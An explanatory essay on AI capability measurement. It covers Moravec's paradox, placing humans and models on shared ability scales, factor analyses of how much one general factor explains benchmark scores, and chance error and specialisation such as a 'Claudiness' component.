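A weak positive correlation is very different from the impression that AI does well on tasks people find hard and badly on tasks people find easy. This impression is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that computers could play checkers like adults but could not match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers talk about tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse. They don't discuss the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs, which make dull examples.

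Leaving out the dull tasks, those that are easy for both people and AI or hard for both, can create a perfect negative correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. The correlation is zero. If everyone ignores the 200 dull tasks, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other, and the correlation becomes −1. The same would happen if the full set had a positive correlation.

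Some benchmarks deliberately select for such gaps. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* describes ClockBench as following an "easy for humans, hard for AI" approach, like ARC-AGI and SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. Alek Safar drew its clock faces from scratch, in 36 designs with different numerals and orientations, so that models could not have seen them in training. Because of the selection, these tests cannot show how common the gaps are, but they can show that gaps exist. One well-measured gap is enough to refute a strict common scale, even if the test was designed to find it.

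### Putting people on the models' scale

Psychologists have a name for the condition that a common scale must meet. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI. A test is measurement invariant if people or models with the same value of the latent variable have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$F$ is the distribution of scores $X$, $\xi$ is the latent variable, $y$ is a value of it and $g$ is the group. The condition fails in the worked example because no single ability value, combined with the models' difficulties, gives both of the person's scores. A weaker condition, that the two groups have equal slopes, still holds. Both groups have slopes of 1, so an extra unit of ability helps a person and a model equally, and only the difficulties differ. That would let researchers compare how scores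 rise within each group, but not say which group has more ability.

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to stop interpreting AI scores on human tests as evidence of human traits and to develop tests for AI instead. Their argument is persuasive about traits such as intelligence and personality, but we can still compare the scores themselves. A model that outscores experts on a science exam has answered more questions correctly, even if the exam measures something different in models than in people.

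Before its four-axis model, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried a scale with one axis. It entered groups of people into Ho and colleagues' benchmark data as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above the experts. This happened because the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which count as very difficult because AI models did badly on them, while the experts had mostly taken science exams, which count as easier. When the lab filled in the missing human scores with guesses, most expert groups moved back above the average human, who still ranked too high. Missing data therefore caused much of the error, and the lab suspects it caused the rest.

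Dropping eight tests that people find easy produced a sensible order:

- average humans at 0.55
- skilled generalists, meaning highly educated people outside their own field, at 1.54
- domain experts at 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro
- committees of domain experts at 2.97, just above GPT-5 at 2.81
- top performers at 4.53

The lab had kept only the benchmarks on which human and AI difficulty roughly agreed, so this order is not evidence for a common scale. It shows that people and models can share a scale for technical and scientific questions once someone has removed the tests that don't fit it. Most of the human groups also had only two to four scores each.

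### Four abilities instead of one

The lab's later model gives each test-taker four abilities and brings the human-easy benchmarks back. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, which state how much each ability counts towards it, and a difficulty that the weighted sum of abilities has to clear. In symbols, the expected score of test-taker $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)}}$$

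where $\theta_{mk}$ is ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is the benchmark's loading on it, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $g_b$ is the score that guessing would give, for example 25% on an exam with four options. Because the abilities add up, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but that calculation never settled on an answer.

In the worked example, two axes would be enough. If the exam depended only on the first ability and the clocks only on the second, model C would be at (2, 0) and the person at (−2, 4). But with one axis for each test, any scores would fit, so a good fit would not be evidence for the extra axes. A fairer test is whether the extra axes help predict scores that were left out of the calculation.

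Four axes predicted left-out scores better than one. The lab measured prediction by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that each version gave to those scores, and four axes beat one by about 1,000, with a standard error of 33. Three axes did about 190 worse than four. The comparison used all the benchmarks and included people, so some of the gain must come from no longer forcing humans and AI onto one line. That can hardly explain all of it, because the data contain only about fifty human scores, and each would have to account for about 20 units. The models' own scores must also have more than one dimension, although the size of the gain doesn't show how important the extra dimensions are. The lab also entered each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker, so a left-out score may have had near-duplicates among the remaining scores. That would make prediction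 look easier than it is for a new model.

The lab named each axis after the benchmark that depends on it most purely, and extended the trend in record scores on three of them. The table gives the lab's main estimates from the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | About level with skilled generalists | Domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
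| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Probably above every human group | Already past every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (programming), Remote Labor Index (freelance work), GBAEval | Reaching skilled generalists | Committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question sets | Not tested on the defining benchmarks | None |

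The benchmarks measure less than the axis names suggest. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on the scientific axis, but the lab notes that this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On WMDP's chemistry questions, the best model scores 80.9% and specialists score 43.3%. People score higher than models on Legacy QA, but only because nobody has run the benchmarks that define it on models newer than mid-2024.

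The data are also very sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and about six scores for the average test-taker. Repeated runs of the calculation on the scores alone produced two different sets of axes. The lab had to add two assumptions to get a single set, so that set comes partly from the assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists, and committees at least as good as their members, on every axis. The second is that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Both are plausible, and together they improved the prediction of left-out scores by about 107, much less than the extra axes did.

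The forecasts depend heavily on the first assumption. The lab's table of human scores has no domain expert scores for any of the three puzzle benchmarks that typify Fluid Intelligence. The experts' position on that axis, and the date when models are forecast to overtake them, therefore come largely from the rule that experts cannot be worse than skilled generalists. The table has no human scores at all for the three benchmarks that typify Agentic Capabilities.

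Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs place the human groups differently but fit the scores equally well. In those runs, the best models are still below average humans on Fluid Intelligence and about to pass every human group on Agentic Capabilities. The 95% ranges around the crossing dates span several years and are wider on the agentic axis.

The minority runs' estimate that models trail average humans was soon wrong for the newest model, at least on the ARC-AGI puzzles. People's near-perfect scores there come from groups of strong solvers or from panels in which only some members had to succeed. The average individual got 77% on the first set and 60% on the second. GPT-6, released days after the lab's estimates, scored far higher on both and matched the 98% that STEM graduates had reached on the first set.

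### Is one line good enough for a graph?

The blog post about the 269 words criticized graphs in which AI climbs a single line of intelligence past humans. Its readers disagreed about whether such graphs mislead. One pointed out that language models produce tokens, chunks of text that need not match words, so for a model the task resembles asking a person to speak until they have said 269 words beginning with T. That explains the failure, but it also supports the post, since it means the task's difficulty differs between models and people. Another reader observed that the problem is not specific to AI, since a chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic man at choosing a path through the trees, yet people still place chimpanzees below humans on such graphs.

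The best reply accepts that current abilities are uneven. The commenter argued that one line is good enough to show the overall change if AI goes from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. This logic is sound at both ends, because a model that beats a person on every task, or loses on every task, also does so on average, however the tasks are weighted. In between, the answer depends on the weights. If a person scores 60% on each of two tasks and a model scores 90% and 30%, the model is ahead when the first task has more than half the weight and behind when it has less.

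How much the weights matter therefore depends on how long the middle period lasts. The lab estimates that models passed people on the scientific axis by 2023 and will pass the top performers on puzzles in mid-2028. That is a gap of about five years, though the end date is very uncertain, and those axes leave out reading clocks and doing housework. Such a gap may be negligible on a graph that covers a century, but it matters to someone deciding in 2026 which work to hand over to AI, because a single line doesn't show the order in which models overtake people at different tasks.

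One reader asked the post's author whether the line would at least describe the long-run trend if AI did surpass humans broadly. The author still said no, arguing that a model that is superhuman at group theory and only moderately good at ordering pizza has no useful position on the line. Other readers thought the examples were going out of date too quickly to support that view. One gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, which got it right. The author had already corrected the post's claim that Gemini could not finish a Pokémon game.

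## How much of the difference between models does one factor explain?

If AI models that do better on one test also tend to do better on others, a single factor can explain much of the variation in their scores. In most large studies of AI models, one factor or component explains between two-thirds and four-fifths of that variation. Among people, the usual figure is 40% to 50%. But researchers have found anywhere from one to eight factors in AI models' scores, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in their methods.

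### An example with six tests

Suppose 100 models take six tests, three in mathematics and three in language. Scores on two tests of the same subject correlate at 0.80, and scores on two tests of different subjects correlate at 0.50.

Researchers can summarise such results with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They usually rescale the scores first so that each test contributes one unit of variation. A component's eigenvalue is the number of units it accounts for. Here the first component is the sum of all six scores, with an eigenvalue of 4.1 out of 6. The second is mathematics minus language, at 1.1. The other four have eigenvalues of 0.2 each.

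A component can include luck and quirks that belong to a single test. Factor analysis avoids this by dividing each test's variation into a part shared with other tests and a part unique to that test. In this example, the shared part is 0.8 units per test. The first factor has a loading of 0.81 on every test, which implies a correlation of 0.65 between every pair of tests. That is too low for tests of the same subject and too high for tests of different subjects. The second factor has loadings of 0.39 on mathematics and −0.39 on language. It adds 0.15 to the correlations within a subject and subtracts 0.15 from those between subjects, which gives the actual correlations of 0.80 and 0.50.

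The same scores therefore yield three different answers to the question of how much one dimension explains:

| Measure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| First component, as a share of all variation | 68% |
| First factor, as a share of all variation | 65% |
| First factor, as a share of common variation | 81% |

Researchers can also rotate the factors, which means describing the same pattern along different axes. One rotation replaces the general factor and the contrast between subjects with a mathematics factor and a language factor, each explaining 40% of all variation, and fits the data exactly as well. So a study that reports several factors of similar size may still have a strong general factor in its data.

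Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep those with an eigenvalue above 1, since a smaller factor accounts for less variation than a single test does. That gives two factors here. But even random scores produce some eigenvalues above 1, because a few columns correlate by chance. Parallel analysis is stricter because it accounts for this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of models and tests, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in 95% of the random tables.

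With 100 models and six tests, the second-largest eigenvalue of random data is typically about 1.2. The contrast between mathematics and language has an eigenvalue of only 1.1, so parallel analysis keeps only one factor. With 5,000 models, the typical random value falls to about 1.03, so parallel analysis keeps the contrast as a second factor. The relationship between the two subjects hasn't changed, but the larger sample makes it easier to distinguish from chance.

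### Why researchers count one factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. These shares were calculated after rotation, so they are compatible with a sizeable general factor, as is the average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. But language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22, which could easily be chance with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse, a trade-off that a single dimension cannot represent.

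*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; final version 2024) used a much larger sample and got a different result. Removing near-copies from 3,862 public leaderboard entries left 591 models. The analysis covered twelve tests, none of which measured next-word prediction. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of all variation.

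That is well above the human figure, but the comparison somewhat overstates how unified the models' abilities are. Nine of the twelve tests came from the same exam, MMLU, and the three composites for specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they measured nearly the same thing. No test involved spatial ability, which broad human batteries include. The tests were also longer and more reliable than human ones, which raises correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

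Even in these data, one factor did not fit well. Parallel analysis supported using one factor, but the one-factor model scored 0.814 on a measure of fit where the usual minimum is 0.95. Ilić and Gignac had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and to allow for extra similarity within three pairs of tests.

The rule for deciding how many factors to keep can alone change the count. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, across 60 models and 44 tasks. They used Kaiser's rule and a target of explaining 85% of the variation. If a general factor explains 70%, more factors are needed to reach that target. The eight do not seem to be accidents of the sample, since all of them reappeared when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random. Some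 are weak, however. The strongest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so it explains only about 14% of the variation even on the task it fits best. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used several rules to estimate the number of factors in one set of scores. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both gave one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards better fit and penalises extra parameters, gave four.

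The choice of tests matters as much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also used Kaiser's rule, reported the highest share, 90%, from just five benchmarks and 19 models. With so few tests, several of them on mathematics or code, other factors have little chance to appear.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks, with every loading above 0.76. They also gave a handful of recent models an image version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on it correlated at 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That estimate is very imprecise because it comes from ten models at most, and the full set of cognitive tests correlated with the same average at 0.86. But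 the result illustrates a limit of factor analysis. A factor is something several tests share, so one unusual test cannot form a factor, however badly the general factor predicts it. A collection with one visual puzzle test would probably still yield a single factor, while a collection with ten might yield two.

The number of components found also depends on which models are tested. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, built the WILD data set by running 65 models on 163 tasks with about 110,000 questions. They excluded models trained to reason at length. One component explained almost 70% of the variation, and up to three components explained more than would be expected from random data.

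| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept | Share of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 | 33%, 31% and 17%, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 smaller | 66% for the general factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% target | 8 | At least 85% for all eight |
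| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | 1 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | Parallel analysis | Up to 3 | Almost 70% for the first |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 79% for the first component |

Including models from many different years makes every correlation between benchmarks look stronger. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI uses this small gap, which suggests that subject matters much less than overall strength, as part of its case for a single index. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that models separated by years differ on almost any task. The models with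 METR time horizons, for example, range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025.

Pooling models released over several years can greatly raise the correlation between two tests. In an invented example, the tests correlate at 0.40 among models released in the same month. Over several years, general progress raises both scores equally and adds three times the within-month variance to each. The correlation over the whole period is then (0.40 + 3) / (1 + 3), or 0.85.

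### Taking out the release date

Zhu tried to measure how much of the general factor is a shared trend of this kind. Zhu's main question was whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that exams do not. The scores came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis had run all the tests the same way, so differences between companies' testing methods could not distort the comparison.

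The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, where a configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had enough scores to enter the study, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results rest on those 96. Four of the benchmarks were economic:

- GDPval, in which judges compare pieces of professional work
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, a set of tasks at a computer's command line
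- τ²-Bench, which tests customer service with software tools
- τ³-Banking, which requires multi-step banking procedures

Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds about an hour before downloading the data, according to the file records, and reported the two that failed. This makes it less likely that the results depend on choices made after seeing the scores.

The scores were closely correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first component had an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of 12, far above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor. A single factor always accounts for 100% of the common variation, so Zhu extracted three to see how much the first accounted for. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variation, or about 65% of all variation, which is almost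 the same as Ilić and Gignac's figure for much weaker models.

Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. To remove the trend, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, kept each model's distance from the line, and repeated the factor analysis on those distances. The first factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

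That fall was 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 that Zhu had set as the threshold, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. Release date could therefore account for nearly half of the first factor's dominance or for none of it. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, leaving 89 models, the share fell by 24.1 points, from 90.2% to about 66%. In both versions, one factor still explains most of the common variation after the adjustment, although the exact share is uncertain.

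Zhu took the idea from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). Kearns adjusted an older leaderboard for how test scores grow with model size, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Companies now rarely publish model sizes, so Zhu adjusted for date instead. For 58 configurations with known training compute, also adjusting for compute did not reduce the general factor any further.

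Subtracting the trend over time also removes real improvement in newer models, so the adjusted figure is not more accurate than the unadjusted one. The adjusted figure, which is lower, is more relevant to someone choosing between models on sale today, because they need to know how strongly scores go together among models of similar age. A forecaster who wants to know whether scores rise together over the years needs the unadjusted figure, because the adjustment removes that shared rise. Neither percentage is enough to establish why scores rise together.

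The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Even after the date adjustment, parallel analysis retained only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But that factor is hard to see as one for paid work, because a harder command-line test that Zhu had classed as scientific coding (0.82) and AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers (0.69), also loaded mainly on it.

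The single factor also describes a fairly narrow range of tests. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark on the list with images, because too few models had scores on it. Some of the clearest weaknesses of AI models involve vision, but without image tests, a separate visual factor could not have appeared in these data.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

If one dimension were enough, a model's overall level would predict its score on a new benchmark as well as a more detailed profile would. Zhu tested this by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting it from the other eleven, using either the plain average of their scores or three factors. In each round, Zhu fitted a statistical method to four-fifths of the configurations and used it to predict the hidden scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu recalculated the factors in every round so that the configurations being predicted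 could not influence them.

R² measures the share of the variation that the predictions account for. It was 0.771 for the plain average and 0.808 for the three factors. The gain of 0.037 is small, removing about a sixth of the error that the average leaves, but its 95% interval, 0.019 to 0.055, excludes zero. Two factors gave a gain of 0.021, four gave 0.058 and five gave 0.059, so the result does not depend on choosing three.

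The plain average predicted much better than the first of the three factors, which reached an R² of only 0.110 when used alone, even though it dominates the scores. Its R² was probably low because Zhu had rotated the factors before using them for prediction, which spread what all the tests share across the three. The low figure is therefore not evidence against a single index.

Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average than for the economic ones (0.048 against 0.037), so the extra information was not specific to economic work. The eleven visible benchmarks always included three economic ones, so the experiment does not show how well exams alone would predict paid work.

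A pattern can be too small to stand out from random eigenvalues and still help predict a particular test. This could explain why parallel analysis in the study supported only one factor even though extra factors improved the predictions. The six invented tests are an example. With 100 models, parallel analysis does not count the difference between mathematics and language as a second factor. But if we predict one of the mathematics tests from the plain average of the other five tests, R² is 0.55, and using separate averages for mathematics and language raises it to 0.72.

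The threshold for a second component was especially hard to reach in Zhu's data. The first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. A second component would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass the threshold of 1.57. It had 37%, four times an equal share. Parallel analysis compares the second component with random tables in which no dominant component accounts for most of the variation, so a second dimension has to be very strong to pass. A prediction test is easier to pass because any reliable reduction in error counts.

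The predictive result depends on the statistical method, which weakens it. The gain appears with ridge regression and elastic net, which both combine their inputs in a linear formula. Zhu also tried two tree-based methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups, for example by whether their average is above some value, and predict a typical score for each group. With these methods, three factors did worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks. The error rose by 0.23 for one method and 0.18 for the other, much more than it fell with the linear methods. The tree-based methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the plain average. They had only about 77 configurations to learn from in each round, and three inputs probably gave them more chances to fit random patterns.

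Straight-line methods could also gain from additional factors even if capability had only one dimension, because the relationship between scores on two tests can be curved. For example, an easy test and a hard one might both follow the formula behind the ECI, with equal slopes. A weak model might score 50% on the easy test and 2% on the hard one, a middling model 88% and 12%, and a strong model 98% and 50%. One number per model produces all six scores, but the three pairs of scores don't fall on a straight line. A straight-line method can use additional factors to approximate the curve, which makes one dimension look like several.

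In one of Zhu's checks, converting percentage scores to log-odds, which straightens S-shaped curves, raised the first factor's share of common variation from 74.5% to 91.8%. In another, using only the order of the models raised it to 94.5%. Zhu presents these checks as evidence that the general factor is not an artefact of the scoring scale. They also suggest that much of the variation outside that factor may come from curvature. The prediction experiment used unconverted scores, so curvature could also explain some of the gain from using three factors.

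Curvature is a less likely explanation for the results of Krumdick and colleagues, because they used item response models, which already include the curve. They compared a version with one ability per AI model to a version with three, a general ability and two others. They gave each version a new AI model's answers to selected questions and used it to predict that model's accuracy on other tasks. With 16 answers, the two versions did about equally well. With 128, the three-ability version had a lower error on every task. The second and third abilities therefore improve predictions, but estimating them takes more than a handful of answers.

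## Are the remaining differences stable specialisations or noise?

A general factor accounts for most of the variation in models' scores, and the rest is a mixture of chance and real specialisation. Chance differences do not repeat, but a model that really is better at programming than its overall level implies should also do well on new programming tests, and so should its successors if the developer trains them similarly. By this standard, Anthropic's Claude models have probably had a lasting strength in software engineering, while OpenAI's newest models seem relatively weak at it. These specialisations are equivalent to a few months of general progress. Many of the smaller gaps between leading models on single tests could be due to chance.

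### How much scores vary by chance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question on a 200-question test. Its score will vary from one such test to another, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percentage points. When two such models take the test, the errors in both scores affect the gap between them, so the gap has a standard error of about 3 points. Two equally good models will therefore differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time, and by more than 6 points about one time in twenty.

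GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science exam, has 198 questions. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 93% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 91%. The uncertainty in that gap is probably a little under 3 points, because both models answered the same questions and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A 2-point lead is still no reason to think that Gemini is better at science.

Comparing many tests at once makes false alarms likely. If two equally good models take 20 tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a gap so large that it would occur only 5% of the time on a single test. Someone who searches a long table of scores for each model's "speciality" will nearly always find one.

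Chance errors also matter more near a test's maximum score. The table shows the standard error on a 200-question test in ECI points, calculated using the slopes of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21).

| Score | Standard error of the score | In ECI points, slope 0.08 | In ECI points, slope 0.21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.5 points | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 2.1 points | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 98% | 1.0 point | 6.3 | 2.4 |

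A score of 98% varies little from test to test, but the curve relating capability to score is so flat there that a one-point change implies a large change in capability. The best models now often score in this range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The same problem occurs near 0%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore calculates a domain score only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain.

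Adding harder questions helps only if there are enough of them. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of capability precisely. Spreading the same number of questions over a wider range of difficulty leaves few at each level, so the results are noisier.

The ECI cannot separate chance from specialisation by itself. Epoch AI estimates how widely scores on each benchmark scatter around the formula's predictions, and any variation that one number per model doesn't explain adds to this scatter. The calculation starts by assuming a typical scatter of about 10 percentage points for a model with an expected score of 50%, which is nearly three times the chance error on a 200-question test. The data can change this estimate, but a large scatter might mean that a benchmark has few questions or that it tests something at which some models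 really are better.

### Differences that repeat but are not skill

Repeating a test removes some kinds of error but leaves others. A change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%, and repeating either run would probably give a similar result. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, according to EconoTimes (2026). Comparing that figure with another model's score on the standard harness would show a large, repeatable gap that came mostly from the harness.

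Reasoning effort has a similar effect. On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra gets 53 at its highest effort setting and 46 at its lowest, while Claude Fable 5.1 gets 53 and 47. The two models are within a point of each other at each of the five settings. Comparing one model at high effort with the other at low effort would therefore produce a gap several times larger than any gap at matching settings. On another version of the index, Astra's scores ranged more widely, from 43 to 57.

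A model can score poorly because it refuses questions, not because it lacks knowledge. On 1 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a benchmark of difficult professional tasks in 11 fields. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) explain in *GDPx* that safety classifiers, which block potentially dangerous requests, lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first in biology, probably because its classifiers are weaker. That advantage might well recur on other biology tests, and it matters to a biologist who needs an answer, but it does not mean that Carbon knows more biology.

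If a model has seen test questions or close copies of them in training, which is called contamination, it gains an advantage that repeats on that test but disappears on a new one. Deliberately training a model for a particular benchmark can have the same effect. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. Developers may also publish only their flattering results, so Epoch runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

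### How the choice of tests exaggerates unevenness

People who build benchmarks look for tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes is useless for ranking them. Kan and colleagues stress how much expertise it takes to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. As a result, models score lower in those fields than they would on a random sample of the work. When GDPx launched, nearly every model scored exactly zero in finance and law.

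This kind of selection can create a gap between equally capable models. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of a set of 400 draft questions, and the builder keeps the 200 that A fails. A then scores 0% on the finished test, while B scores about 50% if its successes are independent of A's.

Whether a second run removes the gap depends on why A failed. If A had a 50% chance on every question and was unlucky on these 200, it will score about 50% next time. But if A reliably solves one half of the drafts and reliably fails the other, the 50-point gap will appear on every run. Only new, unfiltered questions would then show that the two models are equally good. Models released after a benchmark have the same advantage as B, because the builder could not have used them to choose the questions.

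Publicity adds a second selection effect. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written soon after Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Greg Burnham suspected that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them. If so, the best-known benchmarks are a poor guide to how uneven models are on average.

### The "Claudiness" component

Burnham mainly wanted to find out what remains in benchmark scores after removing general capability. Of the 39 benchmarks then in the ECI, Burnham kept those created since 2023. Burnham also kept only models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result where it had several reasoning settings. Many scores were still missing. Burnham converted the known scores to log-odds and estimated each missing one from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight.

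In a principal component analysis of the completed table, the first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, ranging among the twelve most important benchmarks from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Most studies find that the first component explains more, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the variance. The share was perhaps lower here because the benchmarks were unusually varied and included videos, games and desktop computer use.

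The second component was on the borderline of significance in a parallel analysis, and all the others were small enough to be noise. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Agent Company | Office tasks in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | 0.35 |
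| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual puzzles | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model with a high value on this component does better than its overall level implies on the first four benchmarks, and worse on the last three. The first four are agentic, meaning the model has to take many steps and act on the results. Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The ECI scores in the table come from a later data set by Epoch AI.

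| Highest values | ECI | Lowest values | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | GPT-4o mini | 127 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142 | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 142 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143 | o4-mini | 146 |

GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 are 23 ECI points apart but at the same end of the component. This makes "Claudiness" unlikely to be a leftover of general capability, for example from the curved relationship between easy and hard tests. The component's direction is arbitrary, so one could also reverse the signs and call it "OpenAI-ness".

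The ten names are weaker evidence than they seem. Two of them are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two are versions of GPT-4o, and near-copies are bound to have similar profiles. The method for filling in missing scores may also have made models from the same family look more alike. If a Claude model had no OSWorld score, the five most similar models used to estimate it could easily include other Claude models. Burnham and the colleague also interpreted the component after seeing it, and people can find a plausible explanation even for a random pattern.

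Burnham was also cautious about the result, and took it as slight evidence that developers have to work on different abilities separately. The result fitted Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. The better test was whether future models would have the same profile.

### Later Claude and GPT models

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) repeated the comparison in May with domain indices. In most generations, including the recent ones, Claude models did better in software engineering than their general index implied. They did worse in mathematics, but that gap may be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, released in February and April 2026, the mathematics index was within one point of the general index.

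This only partly replicates Burnham's result. The older models and many of the benchmarks were the same in both analyses, so only the newer models provide new evidence. The strengths are also not identical, since no programming benchmark is among the seven with the largest weights on the Claudiness component, which mostly reflects computer use and other agentic tasks. Programming tests often require many steps too, but a model could be good at only one of the two kinds of task.

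Claude's weakness in vision has not been very stable. On Surge AI's test of specialised charts, such as survival curves and candlestick charts, Fable 5.1 scored 46.2%, far below GPT-6 Astra's 71%. That gap fits the old pattern, but the differences within each company's range are about as large. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45%.

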